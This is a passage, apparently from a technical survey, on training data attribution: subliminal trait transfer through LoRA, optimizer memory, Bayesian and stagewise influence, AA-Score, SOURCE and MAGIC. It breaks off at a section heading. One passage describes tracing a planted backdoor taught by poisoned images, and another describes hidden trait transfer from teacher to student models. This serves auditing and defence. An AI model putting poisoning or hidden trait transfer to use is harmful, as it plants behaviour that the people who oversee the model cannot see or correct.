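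The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

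Xu also used LoRA, mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Two copies of the model shared the first 80 updates. For the next eight, one copy trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and the other on numbers from the ordinary base model. Both then received the same eight further updates, none of which used the owl-loving teacher's numbers. F was the log-likelihood of the answer expressing the trait minus that of a reference answer, over a fixed set of prompts.

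### What the optimizer stores

At the end of the owl stage, the copies differ in their parameters w and in AdamW's running averages m and v. To find out which differences mattered, Xu transplanted some of them from the trait copy into the neutral copy and continued training. Transplanting m alone did not immediately change the parameters or outputs, but a difference appeared and grew as later updates used m.

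In runs with an oak-loving teacher, transplanting the full set of differences raised the final F by 0.0152 on average. Transplanting only w and m gave the same rise, and transplanting m alone raised F by 0.0061. Two checkpoints can therefore have identical parameters and still diverge under identical further training, so an auditor who saves only parameters can miss part of the earlier data's later effect.

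Optimizer memory also makes the order of the data matter more. With plain gradient descent, swapping two batches changes the result only through curvature, by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, finds that with optimizer memory the change is proportional to the learning rate. In the earlier momentum example, 10% of a batch's effect arrives at its own step. After two updates, the parameters therefore reflect 19% of the eventual effect of whichever batch came first and 10% of the eventual effect of whichever came second.

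### Future value and the response identity

We can calculate how a perturbation will affect the final F by working backward from the end of training, as Hara and colleagues did for plain SGD, but with the optimizer state included. At each update, the backward pass computes the costate, which is the list of sensitivities of the final F to small changes in w, m and v at that point. Passing the costate back through the optimizer's update rule gives the future value λ_t, the change in the final F per unit change in the gradient at step t.

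Xu connects the two runs by a source strength α. At each step, the optimizer receives

g_t(α) = ½(g_neutral + g_owl) + ½α(g_owl − g_neutral)

so α = −1 is the neutral run and α = +1 is the owl run. Let d_t be the rate at which this gradient changes with α while the parameters and optimizer state stay fixed. Then

F(owl run) − F(neutral run) = ∫₋₁¹ Σ_t λ_t(α) · d_t(α) dα

Each product λ_t · d_t is the owl data's contribution through step t at one source strength. An integral over source strength is needed because both factors change as the run moves from neutral to owl data.

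This identity accounts for the whole difference in F between two runs that have the same continuation. It does not divide the change in F since the start of training, much of which the two runs may share. It also compares training on the owl numbers with training on neutral numbers, not with no training.

As with other path integrals, the credit for each step depends on the path, even though the total doesn't. Xu checked this by switching the eight source updates from neutral to owl one at a time, once from first to last and once in reverse. The totals matched exactly, but in the worst case an update's credit was positive in one order and negative in the other.

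Xu never computed the full integral numerically. Xu measured the difference between the runs directly and predicted it by multiplying the costate of the midpoint run (α = 0) by the whole difference in w, m and v at the end of the owl stage. This is another first-order estimate, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the final F is θ³ − ½θ, and θ is −1 in the neutral run and +1 in the owl run. The slope at the midpoint, θ = 0, is −½, so the estimate predicts a change of −1, but F rises from −½ to +½.

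### One stored difference, three continuations

Xu then ran three continuations, A, B and C, on each pair of copies. Updates in A were built from the sum of two directions, one representing the behavior and the other the average difference between owl and neutral gradients. Updates in C were built from the difference of those directions, and updates in B were orthogonal to both. The table gives F for the owl copy minus F for the neutral copy after the same continuation, averaged over independent seeds.

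| Model | Later updates | Seeds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 7 | −0.658 | +0.008 | +0.658 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 12 | −0.131 | −0.017 | +0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 9 | −0.299 | −0.017 | +0.241 |

Assuming natural logarithms, 0.658 means the owl data nearly doubled the odds of the owl answer against the reference under C and nearly halved them under A. The result rose from A to B to C in every seed of both models. The size of the stored difference doesn't explain this pattern, because the overall distance between the two Llama copies was almost the same after all three continuations.

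These continuations were designed to produce a contrast, so they show that a reversal can happen but not how often. When Xu replaced the behavior direction with a random one, the gaps between neighboring continuations were consistent in sign across all seven seeds but only about a fifth as large. The average ordering was the same for four other traits, but the gaps were only about a twentieth to a fifth as large as those for owls.

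The results also reflect small training perturbations in general more than anything specific to owls. In a single comparison without repeated seeds, Xu replaced the owl signal with random gradient noise of the same size. F changed by +0.082 with chat-style prompts (+0.068 with the owl data), −0.283 with plain text (−0.255) and +0.389 with number sequences (+0.534). The noise and the owl data had similar effects, and in both cases the sign depended on the prompt format. In Llama, the differences in likelihood didn't produce a detectable difference in the generated text.

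### Predicting signs under ordinary training

For a more realistic test, Xu continued training seven pairs of Qwen copies on ordinary data, using six random schedules for each pair. The midpoint shortcut predicted the sign of the owl effect correctly in all 42 cases, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been correct in 29. In a similar test on Llama, the shortcut got 51 of 54 signs right, including all 21 cases where the effect was clearly different from zero.

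The Qwen score may reflect differences between seeds more than differences between continuations. Xu points out one negative continuation within a single seed. If the other 12 negative results came from two seeds in which all six continuations were negative, a rule that assigned one sign to each seed would have scored 41. In that case, ordinary data schedules would have reversed the sign only once.

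The predicted sizes are better evidence that the continuation matters. Xu compared the shortcut's squared error with three simple baselines:

- predicting no effect
- applying the slope of F at the end of the owl stage directly to the stored difference, which amounts to an ordinary first-order score
- giving all six continuations of a seed the same average prediction

The shortcut beat all three baselines in all seven seeds when it followed all eight later updates, but lost to the best baseline in every seed when it followed only the first one, two or four. A score that takes less computation, which multiplied the stored parameter difference by the later training gradients, got only 17 of 42 signs right. This isn't surprising, since that score doesn't use the gradient of F.

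The predictor also did poorly with weak sources. With 1,024 of the 1,831 examples in the full owl data set, it still beat the baselines in every seed, but with 256 or 512 the result varied by seed, and with 128 it was worse than the baselines on average. Linearization error should shrink as the source gets weaker, so the likely problem is that the differences between continuations become too small to distinguish from noise. This matters for an auditor asking about one document, which would usually be a much weaker source than 128 examples.

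### Influence as a covariance

An example's influence can also change sign even when the later training does not change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks influence across successive checkpoints of a run. It uses the local Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed for single checkpoints in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

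The method replaces the one trained model with a probability distribution over nearby parameter values, in which values with a lower training loss are more likely:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ_t‖²)

ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and its weight βᵢ is normally 1. The last term keeps θ close to the checkpoint θ_t. The influence of example i on F is the rate at which the average of F changes as βᵢ grows. A slightly larger βᵢ makes parameter values with a low ℓᵢ more likely. If F also tends to be low at those values, its average falls. The exact result is

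influence of i on F = −Cov(ℓᵢ, F)

In these experiments F is the loss on another example. A positive covariance means that the two losses tend to rise and fall together, so the influence is negative and example i helps. To estimate the covariance, researchers run noisy gradient descent around the checkpoint and record both losses along the way. This avoids inverting the Hessian, which classical influence functions require.

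Summed over the training set, Bayesian influences give the response of F to a slightly larger weight on all the data. They aren't complete, because this sum is a different quantity from the change in F during training.

The theory behind the stagewise paper predicts that the distribution can shift abruptly from one group of solutions, or phase, to another. During the shift, both phases have some probability. The covariance is then the average covariance within the phases plus

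π_old π_new (difference in mean ℓᵢ)(difference in mean F)

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of the two phases. This extra term is largest when they are equal.

Suppose the covariance is +0.1 within each phase, so example i helps. Moving to the new phase lowers the mean loss on i by 1 and raises the mean F by 1. When both phases have probability ½, the difference between them adds ½ × ½ × (−1) × 1 = −0.25 to the covariance. The total is then −0.15, so the example harms. Well before or after the transition, only the +0.1 remains, so the sign flips during the transition and then flips back. The flip can be permanent if the covariances within the two phases have opposite signs.

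### Dogs, sparrows and brackets

The stagewise paper first tests this on a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Early on, training on "dog" helps it learn "sparrow" because both are animals. But while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" interferes with learning "sparrow", probably because extra weight on "dog" pulls the features shared by all animals toward those of mammals.

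A formula derived for this network gives the same pattern, and so does retraining without "dog". The agreement is partly due to selection, because the researchers plotted the sampling settings whose results correlated best with retraining. However, the correlation changed smoothly across settings.

With enough training, the influence of "dog" on "sparrow" must fade to zero. Each living thing has its own input, so a fully trained network fits "sparrow" perfectly whether or not "dog" was in the training data. A score computed only at the end of training would not reflect the early help or the later harm.

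The researchers also removed "dog" for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removal hurt performance on "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000, matching the extremes of the measured influence. They measured the loss only during each removal, so this test confirms the short-term effect but not the effect on the final network.

In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, average influences between token types show that opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon came to harm each other. These averages hide differences between kinds of brackets, since matching curly, square and angle brackets came to help each other, but matching parentheses did not.

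These measurements call for some caution. Kreer and colleagues found that on an image classifier, Bayesian influence predicted retraining results about as well as a leading approximation to influence functions, but it did worse than that approximation in fine-tuning Pythia-14M, probably because sampling is harder in language models. There is also no established way to choose the sampling settings, which partly determine what the method measures.

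A training experiment on induction in the stagewise paper provides stronger evidence that timing matters. In induction, a model predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer and multiplied the loss on such repeated patterns by four during a single 500-step window. They compared each run with one that had the same initialization and data order but no extra weight.

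- In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed induction or prevented it from developing properly.
- From step 2,000 to 2,500, it made little difference to the timing.
- In windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it sped induction up. The attention heads responsible formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about 7,000 in the ordinary run.

Bayesian influence on the ordinary run followed the same pattern. It was more positive in the early windows and fell rapidly in the later ones. Each window had one run, so it's hard to say how precisely these boundaries would hold in other runs.

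### Changing the future or the moment of measurement

Xu kept the perturbation fixed and changed the training that followed, whereas the stagewise measurements of influence were taken at different checkpoints of one training run. In Xu's experiment, the sign depended on how later updates transformed a stored difference. Later updates can reverse the sign even if F has the same slope everywhere, as in the one-parameter example where a later step overshot. For "dog" and "sparrow", the sign changed because the network was learning a different distinction. The induction experiment combines both causes, since moving the window changes the model that receives the extra weight and the training that remains.

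Exact calculations can disagree in this way too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, note that an influence score is defined only for a specified behavior, change to the data and subsequent training. They compared rankings of training examples for a simple image classifier whose loss has a single minimum. Rankings based on one extra update were close to those based on five, but nearly uncorrelated with rankings based on the classical formula for training the model back to its minimum.

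A static score is a single number computed for an example at one checkpoint. If that is the checkpoint where the example was used, the score can correctly measure the example's share of the change at that step, but Xu's results show that it can't determine the example's effect on a model that trains further. An auditor who wants to know that effect has to specify the later data and the optimizer state, and a developer who fine-tunes the model after the audit may reverse the effect.

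Even exact credits change as training continues. In one Qwen run that kept training on owl data, Xu compared the credits at updates 144 and 160. The new owl data contributed +1.049, but the total credit for the earlier owl data fell by 1.150, so the owl effect fell by 0.100 overall.

A static score computed from the final checkpoint measures that model's sensitivity to an example and may miss the example's earlier effect. In their paper on temporal dependence, Wang and colleagues note that classical influence functions give identical copies of an example the same score wherever they appeared in training. But for a Pythia-410M run, they estimated that a batch's average influence on the final model varied strongly with its position. It was high at the very start, low for a long stretch, and then rose again toward the end. Later examples on the same subject also tended to reduce an earlier example's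 influence.

Adding up scores over many checkpoints includes the earlier stages, but according to the stagewise paper, help at one stage can cancel harm at another. This cancellation is correct in a complete attribution if the contributions really did offset each other. Xu found such a case in SmolLM2, a small language model, where three source updates received credits of −0.00121, +0.00060 and +0.00041, for a net effect of −0.00020. Reporting only the net figure would make the data look almost irrelevant, so an auditor should also keep each stage's total.

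## AA-Score and SOURCE: crediting whole segments of training

Suppose a developer trains a model in two stages, A and then B. Stage A alone would raise the behavior function F by 10, stage B alone would raise it by 20, and both together raise it by 15. There are at least three ways to credit the stages:

| Method | Stage A | Stage B | Sum (measured change: +15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of occurrence | +10 | +5 | +15 |
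| Effect of removal | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | +2.5 | +12.5 | +15 |

Crediting stages by order of occurrence means subtracting the checkpoint before each stage from the one after it. F rose by 10 during A and by another 5 during B, so A gets +10 and B gets +5. The effect of removal compares the final model with one that skipped the stage. Without A, F would have risen by 20 instead of 15, so the effect of A is −5. The Shapley value averages what a stage adds with and without the other stage, which gives A +2.5, the average of +10 and −5.

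All three rows are exact, so the sign of A's credit depends on the question. An auditor who asks when F rose in this run should use +10. A developer deciding whether to include A next time should use −5, because leaving it out would give a higher F. The removal effects sum to zero even though F rose, so they can't be shares of the rise. B gets +5 in both of the first two rows because removing the last stage leaves the checkpoint before it, so the last stage's removal effect is always the difference between two measured values.

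### Order dependence and the cost of Shapley values

Checkpoint differences sum to the total change in F for any number of stages, but each stage's share depends on the order. If B had come first and F had still risen by 15, B would have received +20 and A −5. In practice, swapping the stages would usually change the final F too. When two stages teach the same thing, the earlier one gets most of the credit.

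Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, defend this for dividing a model's value among the companies that supplied its data. In one example, two suppliers provide identical data for consecutive stages. The first stage adds 5 to the model's value and the second adds 1. If the second stage would also have added 5 when run on the untrained model, both Shapley values are 3. Zheng and colleagues prefer 5 and 1, because the Shapley calculation relies on a training run that never happened. Sometimes that run isn't well defined. For example, a service that checks a data set's labels can't be run without the data set.

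Their rule keeps the stages in their actual order and uses Shapley values only among items within a stage. They prove that only this rule satisfies a version of the Shapley axioms restricted to situations that arise in that order. With one item per stage, the rule reduces to checkpoint differences. The proof depends mostly on the restriction, which excludes the comparison that gives A a negative effect. The rule seems right for describing how a run unfolded, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a stage was worth including.

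An exact Shapley value over n stages requires F for all 2ⁿ subsets. The actual run supplies n + 1 of these values, one from the starting model and one from the checkpoint after each stage. With two stages, only the value for B alone is missing, but with ten stages, 1,013 values are missing. Each takes one more stage of training if the developer saves every intermediate model. For example, the run with stages 1 and 3 can start from the checkpoint after stage 1. *Data valuation* (2023) lets the outcome depend on the order of the items as well as on which are present. Ten stages have nearly 10 million such ordered selections.

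These problems disappear in a special case. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that train a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The methods train on one data source after another, and the loss at each stage depends on how far the log-probabilities have moved since the stage began. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is unique, a source changes the log-probability of one answer relative to another by the same amount, whatever the model learned before. If F is this relative log-probability, the contributions add up. Checkpoint differences, removal effects and Shapley values are then equal, and a developer with nine sources needs nine training runs instead of 511.

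Real training stops short of the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the idea on nine sources and four language models. They changed the order of the sources and also predicted combined models from models trained on single sources. The average errors in relative log-probability were at most twice the differences between runs with different random seeds. This is encouraging, but errors of this size could still reverse the sign of a small contribution.

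### AA-Score: estimating the effect of skipping a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the effect of removing a stage without retraining. They define it in the language of potential outcomes, a framework from causal statistics that compares what happened with what would have happened under a different treatment. If S is the set of update steps in the stage, its effect is

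τ_S = F(θ_T) − F(θ_T without S)

In the run without S, the parameters and the optimizer's momentum stay frozen during the skipped steps, and all other steps use their usual batches. A positive effect means the stage raised the final F. In the opening example, τ is −5 for A and +5 for B.

Skipping a step removes the effect of its data, its weight decay, and the movement caused by momentum from earlier batches. A stage that starts with momentum left over from the previous stage therefore gets credit for some movement that the previous stage's data produced.

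The estimate follows the difference between the two runs forward, as SGD-influence does, but it also tracks the velocity v that carries momentum. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum μ and weight decay λ updates the model by

v_{t+1} = μv_t + g_t + λθ_t
θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηv_{t+1}

where g_t is the batch gradient. Suppose the runs differ by a in their parameters and b in their velocity. After another step that both runs take, the differences are approximately

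b′ = μb + (H + λI)a
a′ = a − ηb′

Zhang and colleagues call the matrix that performs this calculation the propagator. For a skipped step t, the calculation starts with the changes the step actually made, θ_{t+1} − θ_t and v_{t+1} − v_t. After the last training step, the dot product of a with ∇F(θ_T) gives the step's score. A stage's Accountability Attribution Score, or AA-Score, is the sum of the scores of its steps. As with DVEmb, an auditor who stores the final a can score new behaviors later.

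By construction, the AA-Score of A and B together is always the sum of their separate scores. Real removal effects don't always add up this way. In the opening example, the separate effects are −5 and +5, which sum to 0, but skipping both stages would lower the final F by 15.

This can cause a wrong sign even within one stage. Suppose F = θ, θ starts at 1, and the stage consists of two gradient steps with ηh = 1.5 and no momentum. Each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. Skipping either step alone would leave θ at −0.5, so each step has an effect of +0.75. AA-Score computes both effects exactly and adds them to get +1.5. But skipping the whole stage would leave θ at 1, so the stage's actual effect is −0.75.

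The sum is wrong because it carries the first step's effect through the second step, even though a run that skips both steps never takes the second. A better estimate would treat the stage's whole movement as one block and carry it only through the steps after the stage. In this example the block estimate is −0.75, which is correct. With a smaller ηh of 0.5, the sum has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, at −0.5 instead of −0.75.

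### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error:

|error| ≤ ½ C D² e^{2ηΛ(T − s)}

D is the total length of the stage's steps, counting changes in both parameters and velocity, and s is the stage's first step. C depends on how quickly the slope of F and the curvature of the training loss change, and can grow in proportion to the number of remaining steps. Λ is an upper bound on how fast later training can increase a difference between the two runs.

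D is squared because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance. If a stage moves the model twice as far, the bound is four times as large. The exponential appears because each later step can multiply the difference by up to e^{ηΛ}, and so its square by up to e^{2ηΛ}. If each step can stretch the difference by 0.1%, the exponential is about 7 with 1,000 steps remaining and about 500 million with 10,000 remaining. A short fine-tuning stage near the end is therefore much easier to score than early pretraining.

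The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar. In a direction where the curvature is 20, a parameter difference of 1 adds 20 to the velocity difference at the next step. This difference is included in the bound as stretching, so the bound grows at least 400-fold with each remaining step. The proof also applies to the block estimate, not to the sum of step scores that defines AA-Score. In the two-step example, the sum has the wrong sign even though the training loss is quadratic and F is a straight line, which makes C zero and the bound on the error zero.

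### How well AA-Score matches retraining

On small digit classifiers (MNIST), AA-Scores had an average correlation of 0.946 with the results of skipping a stage. DVEmb, adapted to stages by summing its scores for individual examples, averaged 0.942. Larger models were then trained in three stages with different data in each. One recognized blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), one detected toxic comments (CivilComments), and one diagnosed enlarged hearts from chest X-rays.

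| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| CivilComments | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

AA-Score did better than DVEmb in eight of the nine cases, probably in part because it includes momentum and DVEmb doesn't. On CelebA the correlation rises from stage to stage, as the bound would suggest, but on the X-rays it is lowest for the last stage. The last stage doesn't need an estimate, because skipping it leaves the model from the end of stage 2. Measuring F at that checkpoint and at the end of training would give a correlation of 1.

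Each correlation compares test examples within a single stage. A high value means AA-Score identified which test examples the stage affected most. The correlation doesn't show whether AA-Score ranks the stages correctly by importance or gets the signs right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the signs of the scores more directly by looking for the source of a false association. They fine-tuned a Gemma-3 language model to detect toxic comments and divided the run into ten stages. F measured how well the model's predictions matched a label for whether the comment mentioned a religious identity. Eight stages scored positive and two scored negative. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages lowered F, and retraining without the two negative stages raised it. In the same test on CelebA, where the false association was between blond hair and gender, skipping the top two stages lowered F by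 0.113 and skipping the bottom stage raised it by 0.086.

These results support the signs of the most extreme scores, but the experiment didn't test the middle stages.

A stage score also can't separate good and bad data that the model saw at the same time. In another experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in an image classifier, using poisoned images to teach it to give a label chosen by an attacker. When the poisoned images were in separate batches, those batches had positive scores for test images with the attacker's label and negative scores for other test images. When every batch contained some poisoned images, some batch scores were positive and others negative, and they no longer identified a source. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring individual examples in such cases.

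### SOURCE: averaging within each segment

An earlier method, SOURCE, does score individual examples, and uses segments to make the calculation practical. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from SGD-influence, whose factor of (I − ηH) for every later step requires the parameters from every step. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the example's average gradient ḡ, the average curvature H̄ and the learning rate η stay constant within each one. A handful of saved checkpoints is enough to estimate these averages.

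For a segment of K steps, repeated multiplication by (I − ηH̄) is close to a matrix exponential:

C = exp(−ηKH̄)

C describes how much of an earlier difference survives the segment. The example's own effect builds up during the segment to

r = (I − C) H̄⁻¹ ḡ

With L segments, the score is

∇F(θ_T) · (r_L + C_L r_{L−1} + C_L C_{L−1} r_{L−2} + ...)

Dividing by the number of training examples gives an estimate of F without the example minus F with it, the opposite of AA-Score's sign convention.

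In a direction with curvature h, C is e^{−ηKh} and the buildup per unit of gradient is (1 − e^{−ηKh})/h. The table shows both for segments of K = 100 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.1.

| Curvature h | Effect built up in one segment | Share that survives the next segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 37% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.005% |

In nearly flat directions, the buildup is close to ηK = 10, so SOURCE acts like a sum of gradient products and early data have a lasting effect. In steep directions, the buildup is close to 1/h, as in a classical influence function, and later training erases almost all of it. With a single segment, SOURCE roughly reduces to an influence function. In a related result, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the derivative from exact unrolling converges to the influence function plus a component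 in directions with no curvature.

A later step with ηh = 1.5 multiplies an earlier difference by −0.5, but SOURCE's exponential multiplies it by e^{−1.5}, or about +0.22. Because C is never negative in any direction of curvature, SOURCE misses reversals caused by overshooting. It can still represent a reversal caused by a positive part of an effect fading faster than a negative part. Like DVEmb, SOURCE leaves out negative curvature.

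### Unconverged models and several stages

Bae and colleagues mostly used six checkpoints and three equal segments. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, SOURCE reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.46 from a single training run, compared with 0.30 for influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn. Hydra, which unrolls training but sets the curvature to zero, scored only 0.16 even though it uses every step of the run. In that comparison, approximating the curvature helped more than using every checkpoint. Averaging SOURCE's attribution scores over ten runs raised its linear datamodeling score to 0.53.

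SOURCE should have its largest advantage where the assumptions of influence functions fail. In one test, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training labels or target values and stopped training after three epochs, long before convergence. Influence functions then did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In another test, they trained image classifiers on one set of images, then on a second set with a different rotation or style, and predicted how removing first-stage data would affect the classifiers' outputs on second-stage images. Influence functions can't distinguish the stages, so the researchers pooled the data from both when computing them. SOURCE used one segment per stage, and its scores from a single run were usually better than the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

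All these results come from removing large groups of examples. When Bae and colleagues removed only one example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method, partly because the effect of one example is hard to distinguish from training noise. But when they removed a small set of examples that SOURCE ranked as most helpful to a correct prediction and retrained, more predictions flipped than when they removed the same number chosen by other methods. This is some evidence that the largest scores have the right sign.

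Some of SOURCE's error comes from its approximation of H̄⁻¹ rather than from its use of segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) kept the segments but refined the approximation with a few hundred extra iterations. The refined version beat the original in most settings, with an especially large gain for a convolutional image network, where the original approximation makes additional assumptions. The paper also found that influence functions lose much of their accuracy when they leave out directions of low curvature, which is where SOURCE predicts that early data have the most lasting effect.

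### When a segment spans a rapid change

Better arithmetic can't help if the averages are misleading. Suppose F = θ, the curvature is 0.2 throughout, and a segment has 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. An example's gradient is +1.2 for the first 50 steps and −1 for the last 50, perhaps because the model has begun to learn a new distinction. The average gradient is +0.1, so SOURCE gives a score of +0.43 and predicts that F would be higher without the example. But the average ignores the fact that the early contribution has had longer to fade. If we split the segment in two where the gradient changes sign, the score is −1.77 and the prediction reverses.

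Bae and colleagues acknowledge that gradients and curvature may change drastically during the pretraining of large transformers. They suggest using more segments, which takes more computation, and leave the automatic choice of boundaries to future work. An auditor would do better to place boundaries where gradients change direction between neighboring checkpoints than to use equal thirds, the convenient default. A score's sign isn't reliable if a small shift in a boundary flips it.

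Averaging also makes SOURCE less informative about a particular run. It estimates the mean effect over possible batch orders and treats an example the same whether the model saw it at the start or the end of a segment. This may hide real differences, since *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that rankings of data blocks computed with short attribution windows predicted retraining results within the same run but did not transfer to other runs.

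## MAGIC: exact derivatives over full runs and short windows

The approximations in SOURCE, DVEmb and AdamW-influence aren't necessary, because a training run is a sequence of arithmetic operations and software that computes gradients can differentiate through all of it. We give each training example z_i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, where 1 means ordinary training and 0 means leaving the example out. The final value of the behavior function F is then a function of the weights, f(w). The metagradient is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂w_i at the point where every weight is 1. Each entry is the rate at which the final F changes as that example's weight increases, including the example's effect through every later update.

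*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) showed how to compute metagradients for models with billions of parameters. Its algorithm goes backward through the run, as Hara and colleagues' method does for plain gradient descent, but it differentiates the actual optimizer update, without a Gauss–Newton approximation. It keeps a running derivative of the final F with respect to the parameters and optimizer state, which is the costate that Xu used. The algorithm recomputes most intermediate states instead of storing them, and each F needs its own backward pass.

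Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, turned the metagradient into a prediction about retraining. For any subset R of the training data,

F without R − F with R ≈ −Σ_{i∈R} ∂f/∂w_i

so a single metagradient gives a prediction for every possible subset.

### An exact derivative and an approximate prediction

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction for removing an example assumes that f is linear as the example's weight goes from 1 to 0.

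F is again ½θ², with θ starting at 1, and a single example moves θ by −1.5. If the example has weight w, the final value of F is f(w) = ½(1 − 1.5w)². At w = 1, θ is −0.5, F is 0.125, and the derivative of f is −0.5 × (−1.5) = +0.75. MAGIC therefore predicts that removing the example would lower F by 0.75, to −0.625, which is impossible for this F. Removing it would actually raise F to 0.5. The derivative is correct, because slightly more weight would push θ further past the minimum, but the predicted change from removal has the wrong sign.

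The scores also don't add up to the change in F. In this example F fell by 0.375 and the only score is +0.75. With Adam, the scores of all the training examples must sum to zero, however much the run changed F. This is because multiplying every example's weight by 1.1 makes every gradient 10% larger, and so m and √v grow by 10% too. The update depends on m/√v, so it stays the same, and so does the final F. (This is exact if m and v start at zero and the optimizer has no damping constant.) *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the scores for each behavior averaged close to zero in tests on an image classifier and a small language model. MAGIC scores estimate the effects of removing examples and can't be used as shares of the observed change.

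### The original tests

Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initialization, the data order and every other source of randomness, so their retrained models differed only in their training data. Without training noise, a perfect method would get a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 1. With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The best older methods they tried reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. Part of that gap arises because the older methods are designed to predict the average over new runs instead of the behavior of one particular run.

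MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear estimate. For small removals, its predicted losses were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, while the older methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. This close match is better evidence about signs than a high LDS, because adding a constant to every score would make the absolute predictions wrong. But Ilyas and Engstrom illustrate the match with only one random test example per setting.

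They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated that test in *Bergson* with their own code and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for a leading approximation to influence functions.

These runs were short, with 600 steps for the ResNet and 288 for GPT-2 at Quirke and colleagues' batch size. In a longer run of about 1,000 steps, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter model and scored individual tokens by how much they helped on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The highest scores evidently had the right sign as a group, even for a fairly large removal.

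### Why training has to respond smoothly

The straight-line prediction works only if the slope of f stays roughly constant as the weights move away from 1. Engstrom and colleagues call training with this property metasmooth and found that ordinary training often lacks it. Standard routines frequently gave infinite metagradients. One cause is the square root in Adam's divisor, √v, whose slope, 1/(2√v), grows without limit as v approaches zero. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ inside the root caps the slope at 500.

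Another cause is the length of the run. If later updates typically amplify a difference between two runs, the derivative grows exponentially with the number of steps, like the error bound for AA-Score. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, showed that such a derivative can be formally correct and still useless. For example, if the final F varies with an example's weight w as 0.1 sin(1000w), F can never change by more than 0.2, but its slope can be as large as 100, and the exact slope at w = 1 is almost no help in predicting F at w = 0.

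Real training runs do separate after a small perturbation, but not in the way the derivative implies. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same batches after slightly perturbing one of them. At initialization, changing a single weight was enough to make the two reach different solutions. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. The distance between the two models didn't grow exponentially, although a linear estimate would predict that it would. It also grew in nearly the same way whatever the size of the perturbation, whereas in a linear system halving the perturbation would halve the distance.

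Some changes to the training recipe make training smoother. Engstrom and colleagues measured smoothness by training three times, each time shifting the data a little further in the same direction, and checking whether the parameters kept moving the same way. Training was smoother for image classifiers that were wider, normalized their activations before each nonlinearity and had smaller final outputs, though these classifiers lost a little accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, which leaves the data from those steps without scores. A developer can make these changes when planning a run, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't change how it was trained, and a smoother rerun would produce a different model.

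### A full run that overflowed

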